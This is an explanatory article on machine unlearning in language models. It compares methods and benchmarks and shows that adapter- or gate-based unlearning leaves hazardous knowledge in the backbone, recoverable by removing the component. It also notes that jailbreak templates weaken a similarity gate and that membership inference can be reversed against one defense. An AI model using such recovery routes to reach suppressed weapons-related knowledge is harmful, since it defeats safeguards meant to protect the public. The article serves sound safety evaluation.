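# Machine Unlearning: Whether Removed Content Can Be Recovered, and How to Test It

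## What machine unlearning promises, and what counts as getting the content back

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain content, such as a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A developer cannot delete this content like a row in a database, because a language model does not store it as a separate record. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over millions or billions of numbers, which also serve unrelated knowledge. Retraining the model without the content would solve the problem, but it is far too expensive for large models. Unlearning is cheaper, but its main problem as a safety measure is that a model can stop producing content while still holding it.

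### The parts of a model that unlearning changes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units joined by connections. The *weights* are numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training starts from random weights. For each piece of data, the training procedure computes a *loss*, which measures how far the model's prediction was from the right answer. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The *gradient* gives that direction.

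Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, and the resulting weights are its *backbone*. *Fine-tuning* continues this training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, using a small fraction of the compute. Most unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove content from the model.

Developers can fine-tune a model by training an *adapter*, a small added part, while the original weights stay frozen. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. A network stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA keeps such a matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a $B$ and an $A$ of rank 8 together hold 65,536. After training, developers can add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently or keep it as a separate plug-in,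 as *DAgent* (2025) notes. The choice matters for unlearning because anyone who holds the model can remove a separate plug-in and get the original weights back.

### From deletion requests to hazardous knowledge

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They were concerned with privacy, security (an attacker may have planted bad data in a malware detector's training set) and usability. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*. The owner kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search record, because deleting the raw data had not removed its influence on the system.

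One unlearning method suits simple learning algorithms. If a model is computed only from a few running totals over its training data, removing a record means subtracting its contribution from each total and recomputing the model. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

Neural networks have no such totals. Each training step builds on all the steps before it, and the data arrive in random order, so nobody can isolate what one example contributed. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed SISA, a training scheme that splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model that saw the deleted record, from the last checkpoint saved before the record came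 in. On a data set of shopping records, handling eight requests this way was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the harder ImageNet image-recognition task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained network cut that loss to about two points. SISA does guarantee removal, but Shankar and colleagues judge its overhead prohibitive for large language models.

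Unlearning research on language models began with private facts and moved on to whole subjects, including an attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made unlearning a safety measure in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Developers guard against misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers use prompts designed to get past these refusals, known as jailbreaks. Li and colleagues argued that attackers gain nothing from jailbreaking a model that lacks the harmful knowledge.

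This changed the problem as well as the motive. A person who asks for deletion can identify the records to delete, but nobody can list every document from which a model learned hazardous biology. Li and colleagues wanted a method that would cover a whole field using limited samples. They used a collection of related research papers to stand in for the unwanted biology.

### The ideal and the usual compromise

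The *forget set* is the data whose influence unlearning must remove, and the *retain set* is the data on which performance must stay the same. Bourtoule and colleagues give the strict definition of success: training on all the data and then unlearning must produce the same probability distribution over models as training without the forget set.

The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two models trained on the same data can differ in every weight, and models trained on different data can in principle end up alike, so comparing two sets of weights cannot certify unlearning. A looser version, approximate unlearning, allows the two distributions to differ by a bounded amount. Under both definitions, the standard for comparison is a *reference model* that never learned the content. Researchers can build one in a small experiment, but for hazardous knowledge in a large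 model they would have to filter the pretraining data and pretrain again, which is the expense unlearning is meant to avoid.

In practice, most methods fine-tune the model to minimize a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term falls as the model does worse on the forget set, by whatever measure the method uses. The retain term is low when the model keeps its performance elsewhere, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the retain term the task would be trivial, because a model that always answers "I don't know" forgets well but is useless, as *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out.

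The sum of these two terms doesn't closely match the ideal. A model that was never trained on a fact will still make a sensible guess at it, whereas a forget term may reward the model for being as wrong as possible. Neither term measures whether the content is still in the weights.

Three forget terms recur throughout the literature.

*Gradient ascent* tries to undo learning by reversing the sign of the training updates, which raises the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the process does not converge. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

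*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, is their repair. It compares the probability $\pi_\theta$ that the current model gives to an unwanted answer with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the original model gave it, and minimizes the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

over the forget set, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The effect is gradient ascent with a brake. With $\beta = 1$, an answer whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its starting value exerts less than a fifth of its original push on the weights, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the brake disappears and plain gradient ascent returns.

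*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), a method by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes a model to change its activations, the intermediate numbers passed between layers as it processes text. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations of one chosen layer toward a fixed random direction, scaled up in size, so that later layers can make little use of them. On harmless text, it keeps the activations close to their original values.

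In their standard form, all three are *in-place edits*, meaning they change the backbone. The same objectives can also train an adapter and leave the backbone unchanged. For example, *K-Bench* (2026) lists LoKU, a method that updates only LoRA weights.

### Two benchmarks: TOFU and WMDP

TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), solves the problem of the missing reference model by using invented content. The language model GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then apply an unlearning method to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Since no author appears in any pretraining text, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors is a true reference model, and producing it takes little compute.

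Their measure of success is called *forget quality*. For each question about a forgotten author, they compute a Truth Ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. For example, one invented novelist writes historical fiction, and a false answer gives her genre as romance. A model never trained on information about her should have no strong preference between the answers. They then compare the distribution of Truth Ratios from the unlearned model with that from the reference model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models did not differ. A higher value is better, and a value under 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between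 the models.

None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when forgetting 1% of the data. Some did with larger forget sets, but by then the models were close to unusable. NPO later gave the first reasonable results on forgetting half of the data.

TOFU became the usual testbed for unlearning in language models, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still describes it as the de facto one, but it has limits. A high p-value means the test failed to find a difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The test also has less power on the 40 questions of the smallest forget set than on the 400 of the largest, so p-values from forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. Finally, the content enters the model through brief fine-tuning. Based on their experiments, Deeb and Roger (2024) suggest in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from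 Language Model Weights?* that tests on fine-tuned content may overstate how well unlearning holds for content from pretraining, which is where hazardous knowledge comes from.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests real knowledge, using 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues assembled on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the questions cover knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it. The team also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public set as a proxy.

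With RMU they brought three models most of the way to chance while scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, hardly moved:

| Model | Biosecurity, before → after | Cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

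The MMLU average hides some damage. Scores on its virology and computer security questions, the subjects nearest to the forgotten ones, fell steeply.

A low WMDP score is also weaker evidence of missing knowledge after unlearning than before it. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, which is a fair inference for an unaltered model. But once a developer has trained a model to do badly on such material, a score near 25% would be expected whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped showing it.

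### Suppression and removal, reversal and recovery

*Suppression* stops the content from appearing, while *removal* leaves nothing in the model that would let someone rebuild the content with less effort than teaching it anew. Similarly, a library can withdraw a book by deleting its catalogue entry, which leaves the book on the shelf, or by pulping it. A reader who searches only the catalogue can't tell which the library did.

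Deeb and Roger define removal more strictly, in mathematical terms. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the model's weights after successful unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. They apply this definition only to facts that nobody could practically guess. Much hazardous knowledge doesn't meet that condition, because a capable model could work out part of it from the ordinary biology it is supposed to keep. A definition based on the effort needed to recover the content handles such cases better, because it compares the unlearned model with one that has the same general knowledge but never learned the specific content.

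What a method changes and what its inventors intended do not settle whether it removes content or suppresses it. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by intention, placing gradient ascent and NPO under removal and RMU under suppression. Li and colleagues present RMU as a way of removing knowledge, but concede that it may obscure more than it unlearns, because it alters only three layers. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that changing the weights does not by itself establish that the content is gone. Shankar and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, found no method among those they reviewed that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

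The other distinction is between *reversal* and *recovery*. Reversal undoes the unlearning change itself, for example by switching off an adapter that hides the content. Recovery gets the content back by any route, whether or not the change is undone. If a sticker covers a phone number in an address book, peeling it off reverses the change and recovers the number, while holding the page up to the light recovers the number with the sticker still in place. So a developer who shows that nobody can undo an in-place edit, perhaps because no copy of the old weights survives, has ruled out reversal but may have done nothing to prevent recovery.

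If further training makes an unlearned model produce the removed content, that doesn't prove the content was still in the model, because a model can learn any content afresh if the training includes it. Testers control for this by giving a reference model the same training and counting only the difference between the two models, or by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others that do not follow from them. Deeb and Roger used the second method and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining.

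### Who is trying, and with what access

Whether removed content can be recovered depends on what the person trying to recover it can do with the model. Three *access levels* cover most cases. At the lowest, the person can only ask questions through a chat window or a programming interface and see the answers, sometimes with their probabilities. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune the model by submitting training examples to its provider, but they don't have the weights. At the highest, they have the weights, as with any openly released model they download, and can inspect them, alter them, or remove a component that was added to the model.

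Surveys often use the security terms black-box, gray-box and white-box. Black-box and white-box match the lowest and highest levels here. Shankar and colleagues use gray-box to mean extra knowledge about the model, such as its architecture or the fact that it has undergone unlearning, which is different from permission to fine-tune it. Within any level, the *recovery budget* also matters. This is the limit on the data, training steps and computation the person may use.

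How thorough unlearning must be depends on the content. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression enough for copyrighted text, where the complaint is that the model prints the text in ordinary use. They consider true forgetting necessary for hazardous knowledge, because a determined person may obtain the weights.

Providers who keep their weights private can also apply unlearning again after a customer fine-tunes the model and before serving the result, so Li and colleagues excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model. They also proposed serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. Neither measure is available once the weights are public. Li and colleagues say that unlearning on WMDP does not address relearning in open models, so a developer who plans to publish the weights can learn very little from a score near 25% about what a downloader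 could recover.

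## How unlearning with inserted components works, and what it leaves unchanged

What a downloader could recover depends first on where the unlearning method made its change, so an assessor should establish that before looking at any score. Some methods change the backbone's weights. Others add a part, such as an adapter, a gate, or a vector that software applies to the activations while the model runs, and leave every weight that helped produce the content unchanged. Published descriptions can obscure this difference, because developers of both kinds of method say they remove knowledge and report scores on the same benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP.

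### UUE: an adapter behind the feed-forward network

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes UUE (Untargeted Unlearning via Null-space-guided Editing), a method whose update has an exact formula.

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, stacks of similar blocks that process text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In each block, attention moves information between tokens, and then a *feed-forward network* processes each token separately. Earlier research suggested that feed-forward networks play a key role in storing facts, so Wang and colleagues put their adapters directly after these networks in consecutive middle blocks (12 to 18 in LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights).

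For each token, the feed-forward network outputs a vector $h$, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B). The adapter multiplies it by a square matrix $U$, and the block carries on with the result:

$$a = Uh$$

The matrix $U$ starts as the identity $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, so a newly inserted adapter has no effect. Unlearning then changes $U$ to $I + E$. The update $E$ must change the forget set's vectors a lot and the retain set's vectors hardly at all.

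To protect the retain set, Wang and colleagues run it through the model and collect the feed-forward outputs as the columns of a matrix $H_R$. An update with $E H_R = 0$ would leave all of this text untouched, but varied text usually makes at least slight use of every direction in the space, so there may be no exact solution. They settle for the directions that the retained text barely uses. They decompose $H_R H_R^\top$ into its eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the retained outputs extend along it. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold $\gamma$ become the columns of a matrix $W_2$, and

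$$N = W_2 W_2^\top$$

projects any vector onto this *near-null* space. The rule $E = EN$ makes the update respond only to the part of a vector that lies there. Retained text still changes a little, within a limit that the threshold sets:

$$\|E H_R\|_F \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|E\|_F$$

The double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. A smaller $\gamma$ protects the retained text better but leaves fewer directions in which to hide anything.

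UUE gives the forget set's vectors a finite target, because pushing them as far as possible from their original positions would have no end point, the same defect that makes gradient ascent collapse. For each token of a forget example, Wang and colleagues search for a small addition $\delta$ to $h$ that makes the model more confident in the original answer. The target is $-b$, the antipode of the resulting representation $b = h + \delta$. This target doesn't dictate what the model should write instead, such as a stock refusal.

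Let the columns of $H_F$ be the forget set's feed-forward outputs and the columns of $A_F$ the reinforcing vectors $b$. UUE minimizes

$$\|(I+E)H_F + A_F\|_F^2 + \lambda\|E\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } E = EN$$

where the constant $\lambda$ penalizes large updates. The problem has a single solution:

$$E = -(H_F + A_F)\,H_F^\top N\,\left(H_F H_F^\top N + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

With a single forget token, the formula reduces to something easier to read. The adapter's output becomes

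$$h - s\,(h + b), \qquad s = \frac{\|Nh\|^2}{\|Nh\|^2 + \lambda}$$

If most of $h$ lies in directions that retained text doesn't use, $s$ is close to 1 and the output is close to $-b$. If almost all of $h$ lies in directions that retained text uses, $Nh$ is tiny, $s$ is close to 0, and the adapter passes $h$ on almost unchanged. UUE can therefore hide content only to the extent that the model represents it differently from the content it has to keep. This limits its use on hazardous biology, which shares much of its vocabulary and many of its ideas with ordinary biology.

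A variant called UUE-L restricts the update to a low rank, as LoRA does. It sets $E = QPN$, where $Q$ is $d \times r$ and $P$ is $r \times d$, and trains $Q$ and $P$ in alternating gradient steps. At the rank of 32 that Wang and colleagues use for LLaMA-2-7B, the two factors together have less than 2% as many entries as the full matrix.

Neither variant changes any backbone weights, including those in the feed-forward networks and attention parts. Wang and colleagues write that the edit is stored in $U$ and that removing the adapter restores the block's original computation.

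### What UUE achieves on the benchmarks

On TOFU, Wang and colleagues measured forget quality and ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the true one from 0 to 1. The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B after forgetting 5% of the fictional authors.

| Model | Forget quality | Overlap, forgotten answers | Overlap, retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.97 | 0.98 |
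| NPO | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| UUE | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| UUE-L | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

UUE comes much closer than NPO to the retrained model's answers and keeps more of what it should keep. Its forget quality of 4 × 10⁻⁸ is also the highest among the methods compared, apart from its own low-rank variant. But that is about a million times smaller than TOFU's threshold of 0.05, so the statistical test separates the unlearned model from the retrained one with near certainty. UUE cleared the threshold only once, scoring 0.054 on the smallest forget set with a smaller model, Phi-1.5B.

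The answers are often garbled. When asked where one invented author was born, the NPO model named the correct city in full, while the UUE model replied "I can't reliably the birthplace." Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several UUE responses are incomplete or incoherent. A retrained model would give a fluent wrong guess, so a garbled reply is a sign that something has interfered with the answer.

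The results depended on where Wang and colleagues put the adapters. With adapters in the first six blocks of Phi-1.5B, overlap on retained answers fell from 0.92 to 0.67, probably because every later block then received altered input. With adapters in the last blocks, the model still reproduced much of the forgotten text (an overlap of 0.66, against 0.32 for the middle blocks). Replacing the near-null projection $N$ with the identity matrix made the model lose much more of its retained knowledge and lowered its forget quality.

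The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker, and the comparison with RMU needs care. These are the scores for Zephyr-7B, in percent, where guessing gives 25% on each test:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, Wang and colleagues | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
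| RMU as run by Wang and colleagues | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| RMU as reported by Li and colleagues | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |

UUE lowered biosecurity accuracy by about 27 points and general knowledge accuracy by 12. Wang and colleagues present this as a better balance than RMU's, and it is better than that of the RMU model they ran themselves. But the RMU results that Li and colleagues published for the same Zephyr model show lower WMDP scores than UUE on both subjects and a loss of only one point on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

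Part of the gap may come from the general knowledge test, MMLU, which Wang and colleagues say they focused on topics near biosecurity and cybersecurity, where RMU does the most unintended damage. But the choice of topics can't explain why their RMU model still scored 40.9% on biosecurity when the original RMU model scored 31.2%. A poorly tuned baseline more likely explains that difference, so an assessor should not take the claim that UUE outperforms RMU at face value.

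More important for safety, none of these scores shows where the hazardous knowledge is stored. Wang and colleagues describe their result as knowledge removal that preserves the pretrained backbone. If the backbone held the knowledge before and none of its weights have changed, it still holds that knowledge.

### GUARD-IT: a gate and a store of vectors

UUE's adapter acts on every token of every input, so it depends heavily on the projection to protect ordinary text. GUARD-IT, from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), intervenes only when a question involves the forbidden topic, and it requires no training.

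GUARD-IT prepares once for each forget set. A small, separate sentence encoder with 22 million weights turns each document in the set into a vector, with texts on the same topic close together. A standard algorithm then groups the documents into clusters. For each cluster, GUARD-IT runs the documents through the language model and averages the activations at one layer, about a quarter of the way up the stack. The resulting vector stands for the direction in which the model represents that topic. GUARD-IT also computes an average for the retain set, $\bar h^r$, and stores all these vectors outside the model.

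When a user sends a question, the sentence encoder turns it into a vector and the *similarity gate* compares it with the center of each cluster. If no similarity reaches 0.55 (on a scale where 1 means the same direction), the question goes to the unmodified model. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the stored vectors of all matching clusters into a single vector $p$ and subtracts the part that points along the retain average:

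$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot \bar h^r}{\|\bar h^r\|^2}\,\bar h^r$$

It then rescales $v$ to the typical length of the model's activations, giving $\hat v$, and turns each activation $h$ at the chosen layer away from it:

$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha \hat v\|}$$

The fraction on the right restores the activation's original length, because changes in length disrupt the layers that follow. $\alpha$ sets the strength. Turani and colleagues use 0.2 for their smaller models, which turns an activation of typical length by about 11 degrees if it starts at right angles to $\hat v$.

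This small turn has large effects on TOFU. Turani and colleagues report a score that rises as the model assigns less probability to the forgotten answers. On the smallest forget set, it rose from 0.07 to 0.68 in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.62 for a model trained without the forgotten authors. General performance stayed the same to two decimal places. Forget quality was 0.77, and 0.92 in the three-billion-weight version. Both values are far above 0.05, the threshold below which the test detects a difference, but the test is weak on a forget set this small. On the larger set of 200 questions, forget quality dropped below the threshold, to 0.001 and 0.004.

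GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity from 43.1% to 26.5% and on MMLU from 58.9% to 58.1%. Turani and colleagues report 28.2% and 57.5% for RMU on the same two tests, which is close to the figures from Li and colleagues but far from those in the UUE comparison.

The gate protects general performance. When Turani and colleagues removed it and applied a single vector to every input, the utility score of the one-billion-weight model fell to zero. The gate is also the weak point, because a question that fails to trigger it reaches the full original model. The gate fired on 86% of TOFU's forget questions in their plain form. Wrapping the questions in common jailbreak templates lowered the rate to 74%.

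One control experiment bears directly on what TOFU scores can show. Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction, added to the prompt, to refuse the question. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B, on the forget sets of 1% and 5%:

| When the gate fires | Forgetting score | Forget quality | Overlap with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives an instruction to refuse | 0.13 and 0.14 | 0.003 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.80 and 0.72 |
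| GUARD-IT turns the activations | 0.68 and 0.63 | 0.77 and 0.001 | 0.50 and 0.56 |

Turani and colleagues treat this as the difference between a guardrail and effective unlearning. The distinction holds for outputs, since a refusal leaves the true answer as probable as before and the rotation makes it less probable. But the backbone weights are identical in both rows. Turani and colleagues write that the content stays in the parameters, and that GUARD-IT is meant for models whose weights the provider keeps private. A model can therefore score a forget quality of 0.92 without having lost any of the content, because TOFU's main score compares only outputs.

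The rotation also makes the forgotten examples detectable. *Membership inference* tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Before unlearning, five such tests distinguished TOFU's forget examples from unseen ones almost perfectly. With GUARD-IT active, four of them tended to identify the unseen examples as training data instead, because the model now predicted the forgotten examples less well than unseen text. Turani and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the defense can reverse the rule and identify the forgotten examples far better than chance.

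### Gates on single neurons, and layers trained to forget

An added component can also be very small. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (HGU; Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attaches components to individual neurons, the computing units inside the feed-forward network. It samples answers to 512 prompts on which the model is uncertain and trusted documents offer little support. It marks passages as errors if the documents don't back them up and the model would not reliably produce them again. HGU then estimates how much each neuron contributed to the marked passages and selects the top 1% in every layer.

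Each selected neuron gets a gate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which scales its activation:

$$\tilde a = a\,(1 - \gamma)$$

Each gate sets the fraction of the signal to block, so a gate of 0.8 lets a fifth through and a gate of 0 changes nothing. Training adjusts only the gates, lowering the probability of the marked text while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original ones. In a model of seven billion weights, the entire change consists of 3,500 to 4,600 numbers.

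This method has the best scores of those described here. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 24.8% on biosecurity and from 45.8% to 24.6% on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell from 58.6% to 57.7%. The paper's RMU baseline (30.4%, 27.1% and 56.1%, in the same order) is close to the published RMU results, which adds to the doubt about the baseline in the UUE comparison.

In a control experiment for HGU, Zhang and colleagues trained gates on randomly chosen neurons instead of the selected ones. Average accuracy across WMDP's three subjects still fell from 52.6% to 30.1%, compared with 24.4% for the full method, so random gating produced about four fifths of the effect. This suggests that a few thousand trained gates, placed almost anywhere, can keep knowledge from reaching the output, and therefore that a fall of this size doesn't show that the gated neurons held it. Zhang and colleagues treat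 the selected neurons as points of intervention and allow that the same knowledge may also be stored elsewhere in the model.

In a companion test on ordinary school subjects, HGU lowered accuracy to 14.6% on physics, 15.3% on law and 14.2% on economics. The paper presents these as its strongest forgetting results. But a model with no knowledge of a subject scores about 25% on four-option questions by guessing. Scores around 15% are hard to reach without some information about which answer is right, because the model has to avoid that answer more often than a guesser would.

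HGU is also poorly suited to removing hazardous knowledge. It searches for statements that trusted documents do not support, but hazardous knowledge is dangerous because it is correct. Zhang and colleagues say that selecting accurate content for removal requires an outside signal, such as a policy or a record of the content's source.

Inserted layers for forgetting predate these methods. Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, place small "unlearning layers" inside a language model and train them by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of another. The idea has spread beyond text as well. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LEGATO*, use adapters to make an image generator forget one person's face. They freeze the generator's original weights and place an adapter after each of its stages. Every adapter moves the intermediate image representation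 $h$ along a learned path in small steps,

$$h(t+1) = h(t) + \Delta t \cdot f(h(t), t, \theta)$$

where $f$ is a small network with trained weights $\theta$, and the step size $\Delta t$ controls how strongly the generator forgets.

### Why developers choose added components

Developers most often say they use inserted components to save time and computation. LEGATO's adapters require training 95% fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and take 67% less time to update. GUARD-IT's preparation took 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor.

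The time taken by the update alone can be misleading, though, because finding what to change often takes longer than changing it. When Wang and colleagues timed UUE on TOFU's smallest forget set, computing $E$ from its formula took 5.5% of the running time, and finding the near-null directions and building the targets took most of the rest. An HGU run on 10% of TOFU's authors took 2.8 hours on eight processors, of which training the gates took about 0.3 hours.

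Developers also hope to preserve the model's other abilities. Changing shared weights to damage knowledge of one topic tends to damage knowledge of related topics. Freezing the backbone limits that damage, and a gate limits it further by sending unrelated questions through the original model. But a frozen backbone does not guarantee that other abilities are preserved, as UUE's loss of 12 MMLU points shows. An adapter that acts on every input can do as much harm as changing the weights. How well the projection preserves other knowledge depends on how much of that knowledge the retain set covers. When Wang and colleagues cut the sample of general text too far, performance on retained knowledge began to decline.

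Added components also handle successive requests better than weight edits do. Turani and colleagues split the forgetting of 5% of the fictional authors in TOFU into ten requests made in sequence. GUARD-IT's combined score for forgetting and utility stayed at 0.62 in the one-billion-weight model from the sixth request to the tenth. Across the two model sizes tested, the scores of eight of the sixteen runs with weight-editing methods had fallen to zero by the end, because each new edit disturbed the effects of earlier ones.

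Inserted components also let operators adjust or undo the change. Wang and colleagues list the difficulty of reversing full fine-tuning among the problems that UUE solves. With GUARD-IT, an operator can turn the strength up or down without preparing anything again, inspect the stored vectors behind a particular request, and withdraw a mistaken request. LEGATO's step size offers similar control within limits, since too large a step harms the other faces and too small a step makes training unstable. A provider could also give approved researchers the full model, as Li and colleagues proposed, by running a single backbone and leaving the component out for them.

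These are real advantages for a provider that keeps its weights private. But if a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the model can undo the change, which is the method's main defect in that setting. Turani and colleagues accept this, and offer GUARD-IT as a complement to weight-level removal, not a substitute, when a developer releases the weights. They add that the vector store also needs protection, since it is derived from the data the model is supposed to forget.

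### Sorting methods by where the change sits

Wang and colleagues divide unlearning methods for language models into parameter-preserving and parameter-updating ones, but these labels don't show whether a model's original weights have changed. Parameter-preserving methods use prompts and filters to steer a fixed model. Wang and colleagues call them easy to deploy but insecure, because a determined questioner may still extract knowledge from the unchanged model. Parameter-updating methods include those that train newly inserted modules such as adapters. This group therefore contains gradient ascent, which alters the backbone, as well as Chen and Yang's unlearning layers, LoKU's low-rank adapters and Wang and colleagues' own method, UUE, none of which has to change the backbone's weights. The objection to filters applies equally to UUE once someone removes its adapter.

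HGU's labels have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues call HGU an editing method and report prompt-based methods separately as "inference-time controls" because they leave the weights fixed. HGU also leaves the backbone fixed. Both choices make sense for comparing how much training methods need, since an adapter or a gate has to be trained, but an assessor needs to group methods by what happens to the content.

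| | Where the change sits | Where the content is afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking component | In an added part | In the backbone, as before | UUE, GUARD-IT, HGU's gates, a separate LoRA adapter that developers trained to unlearn |
| In-place edit | In the backbone weights | Unknown until tested | Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU in their standard form |
| Storing module | In a part that training filled with the content | Gone with the deleted part, if training kept it out of the backbone | Methods that plan for deletion before or during training |

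Deleting a module that stores content removes that content, while deleting a component that masks content brings it back, though both are distinct parts attached to a larger network and may look alike in a diagram.

Anyone who has both the original and the unlearned model can usually tell whether a method edits the weights or adds a masking component by comparing the backbone weights of the two models. If the weights match and something outside them produces the forgetting, the method uses a masking component, even if it is described differently. If the weights differ, the comparison also shows how much of the model was edited. RMU, for example, changes weights in only three layers.

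The comparison has to cover the model as the developer ships it, because a component can change category before release. As with LoRA, developers can permanently merge UUE's adapter into the backbone. The adapter directly follows the last matrix of the feed-forward network, so multiplying the two produces one ordinary matrix, with no separate part to remove. The merged model counts as an in-place edit, even though it gives the same outputs as the model with the adapter attached. Besides the paper's description of the method, an assessor therefore needs to know whether the released files keep the component separate, whether it runs only on the provider's servers, as GUARD-IT's store would, and whether the original backbone is already public.

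## What comes back when the inserted component is switched off

If an unlearning method freezes the backbone and works entirely through an added component, switching that component off restores the original model exactly, including the hidden content. This requires no training, data, or knowledge of the content. It follows from the design, so it is true however well the method scores on TOFU or WMDP.

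### Why the original model returns exactly

A language model computes its output from its input and its weights. A masking component adds steps to that computation, and each component has a setting at which the added steps change nothing:

| Component | Setting that switches it off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UUE's adapter | $U = I$ | $Uh = h$ |
| GUARD-IT's rotation | $\alpha = 0$, or no stored vectors | $h' = h$ |
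| HGU's gates | $\gamma = 0$ for every gated neuron | $\tilde a = a$ |
| LEGATO's adapters | $\Delta t = 0$ | $h(t+1) = h(t)$ |
| A separate LoRA adapter | $BA$ multiplied by 0 | $W_0 + 0 = W_0$ |

With the inserted component switched off, every layer receives the same inputs and applies the same weights as before unlearning. The outputs are therefore the same too, apart from the tiny rounding differences that any model shows between runs on different hardware.

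Wang and colleagues say that the original model can be recovered under UUE, and Turani and colleagues say that it can be recovered under GUARD-IT by accessing the weights or removing the vector store. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents the same property as a benefit. Its method trains LoRA adapters to make the model's predictions on the forget set more uncertain, up to a fixed limit. According to the paper, disabling the adapters keeps the original model intact, which simplifies rollback, debugging and later requests.

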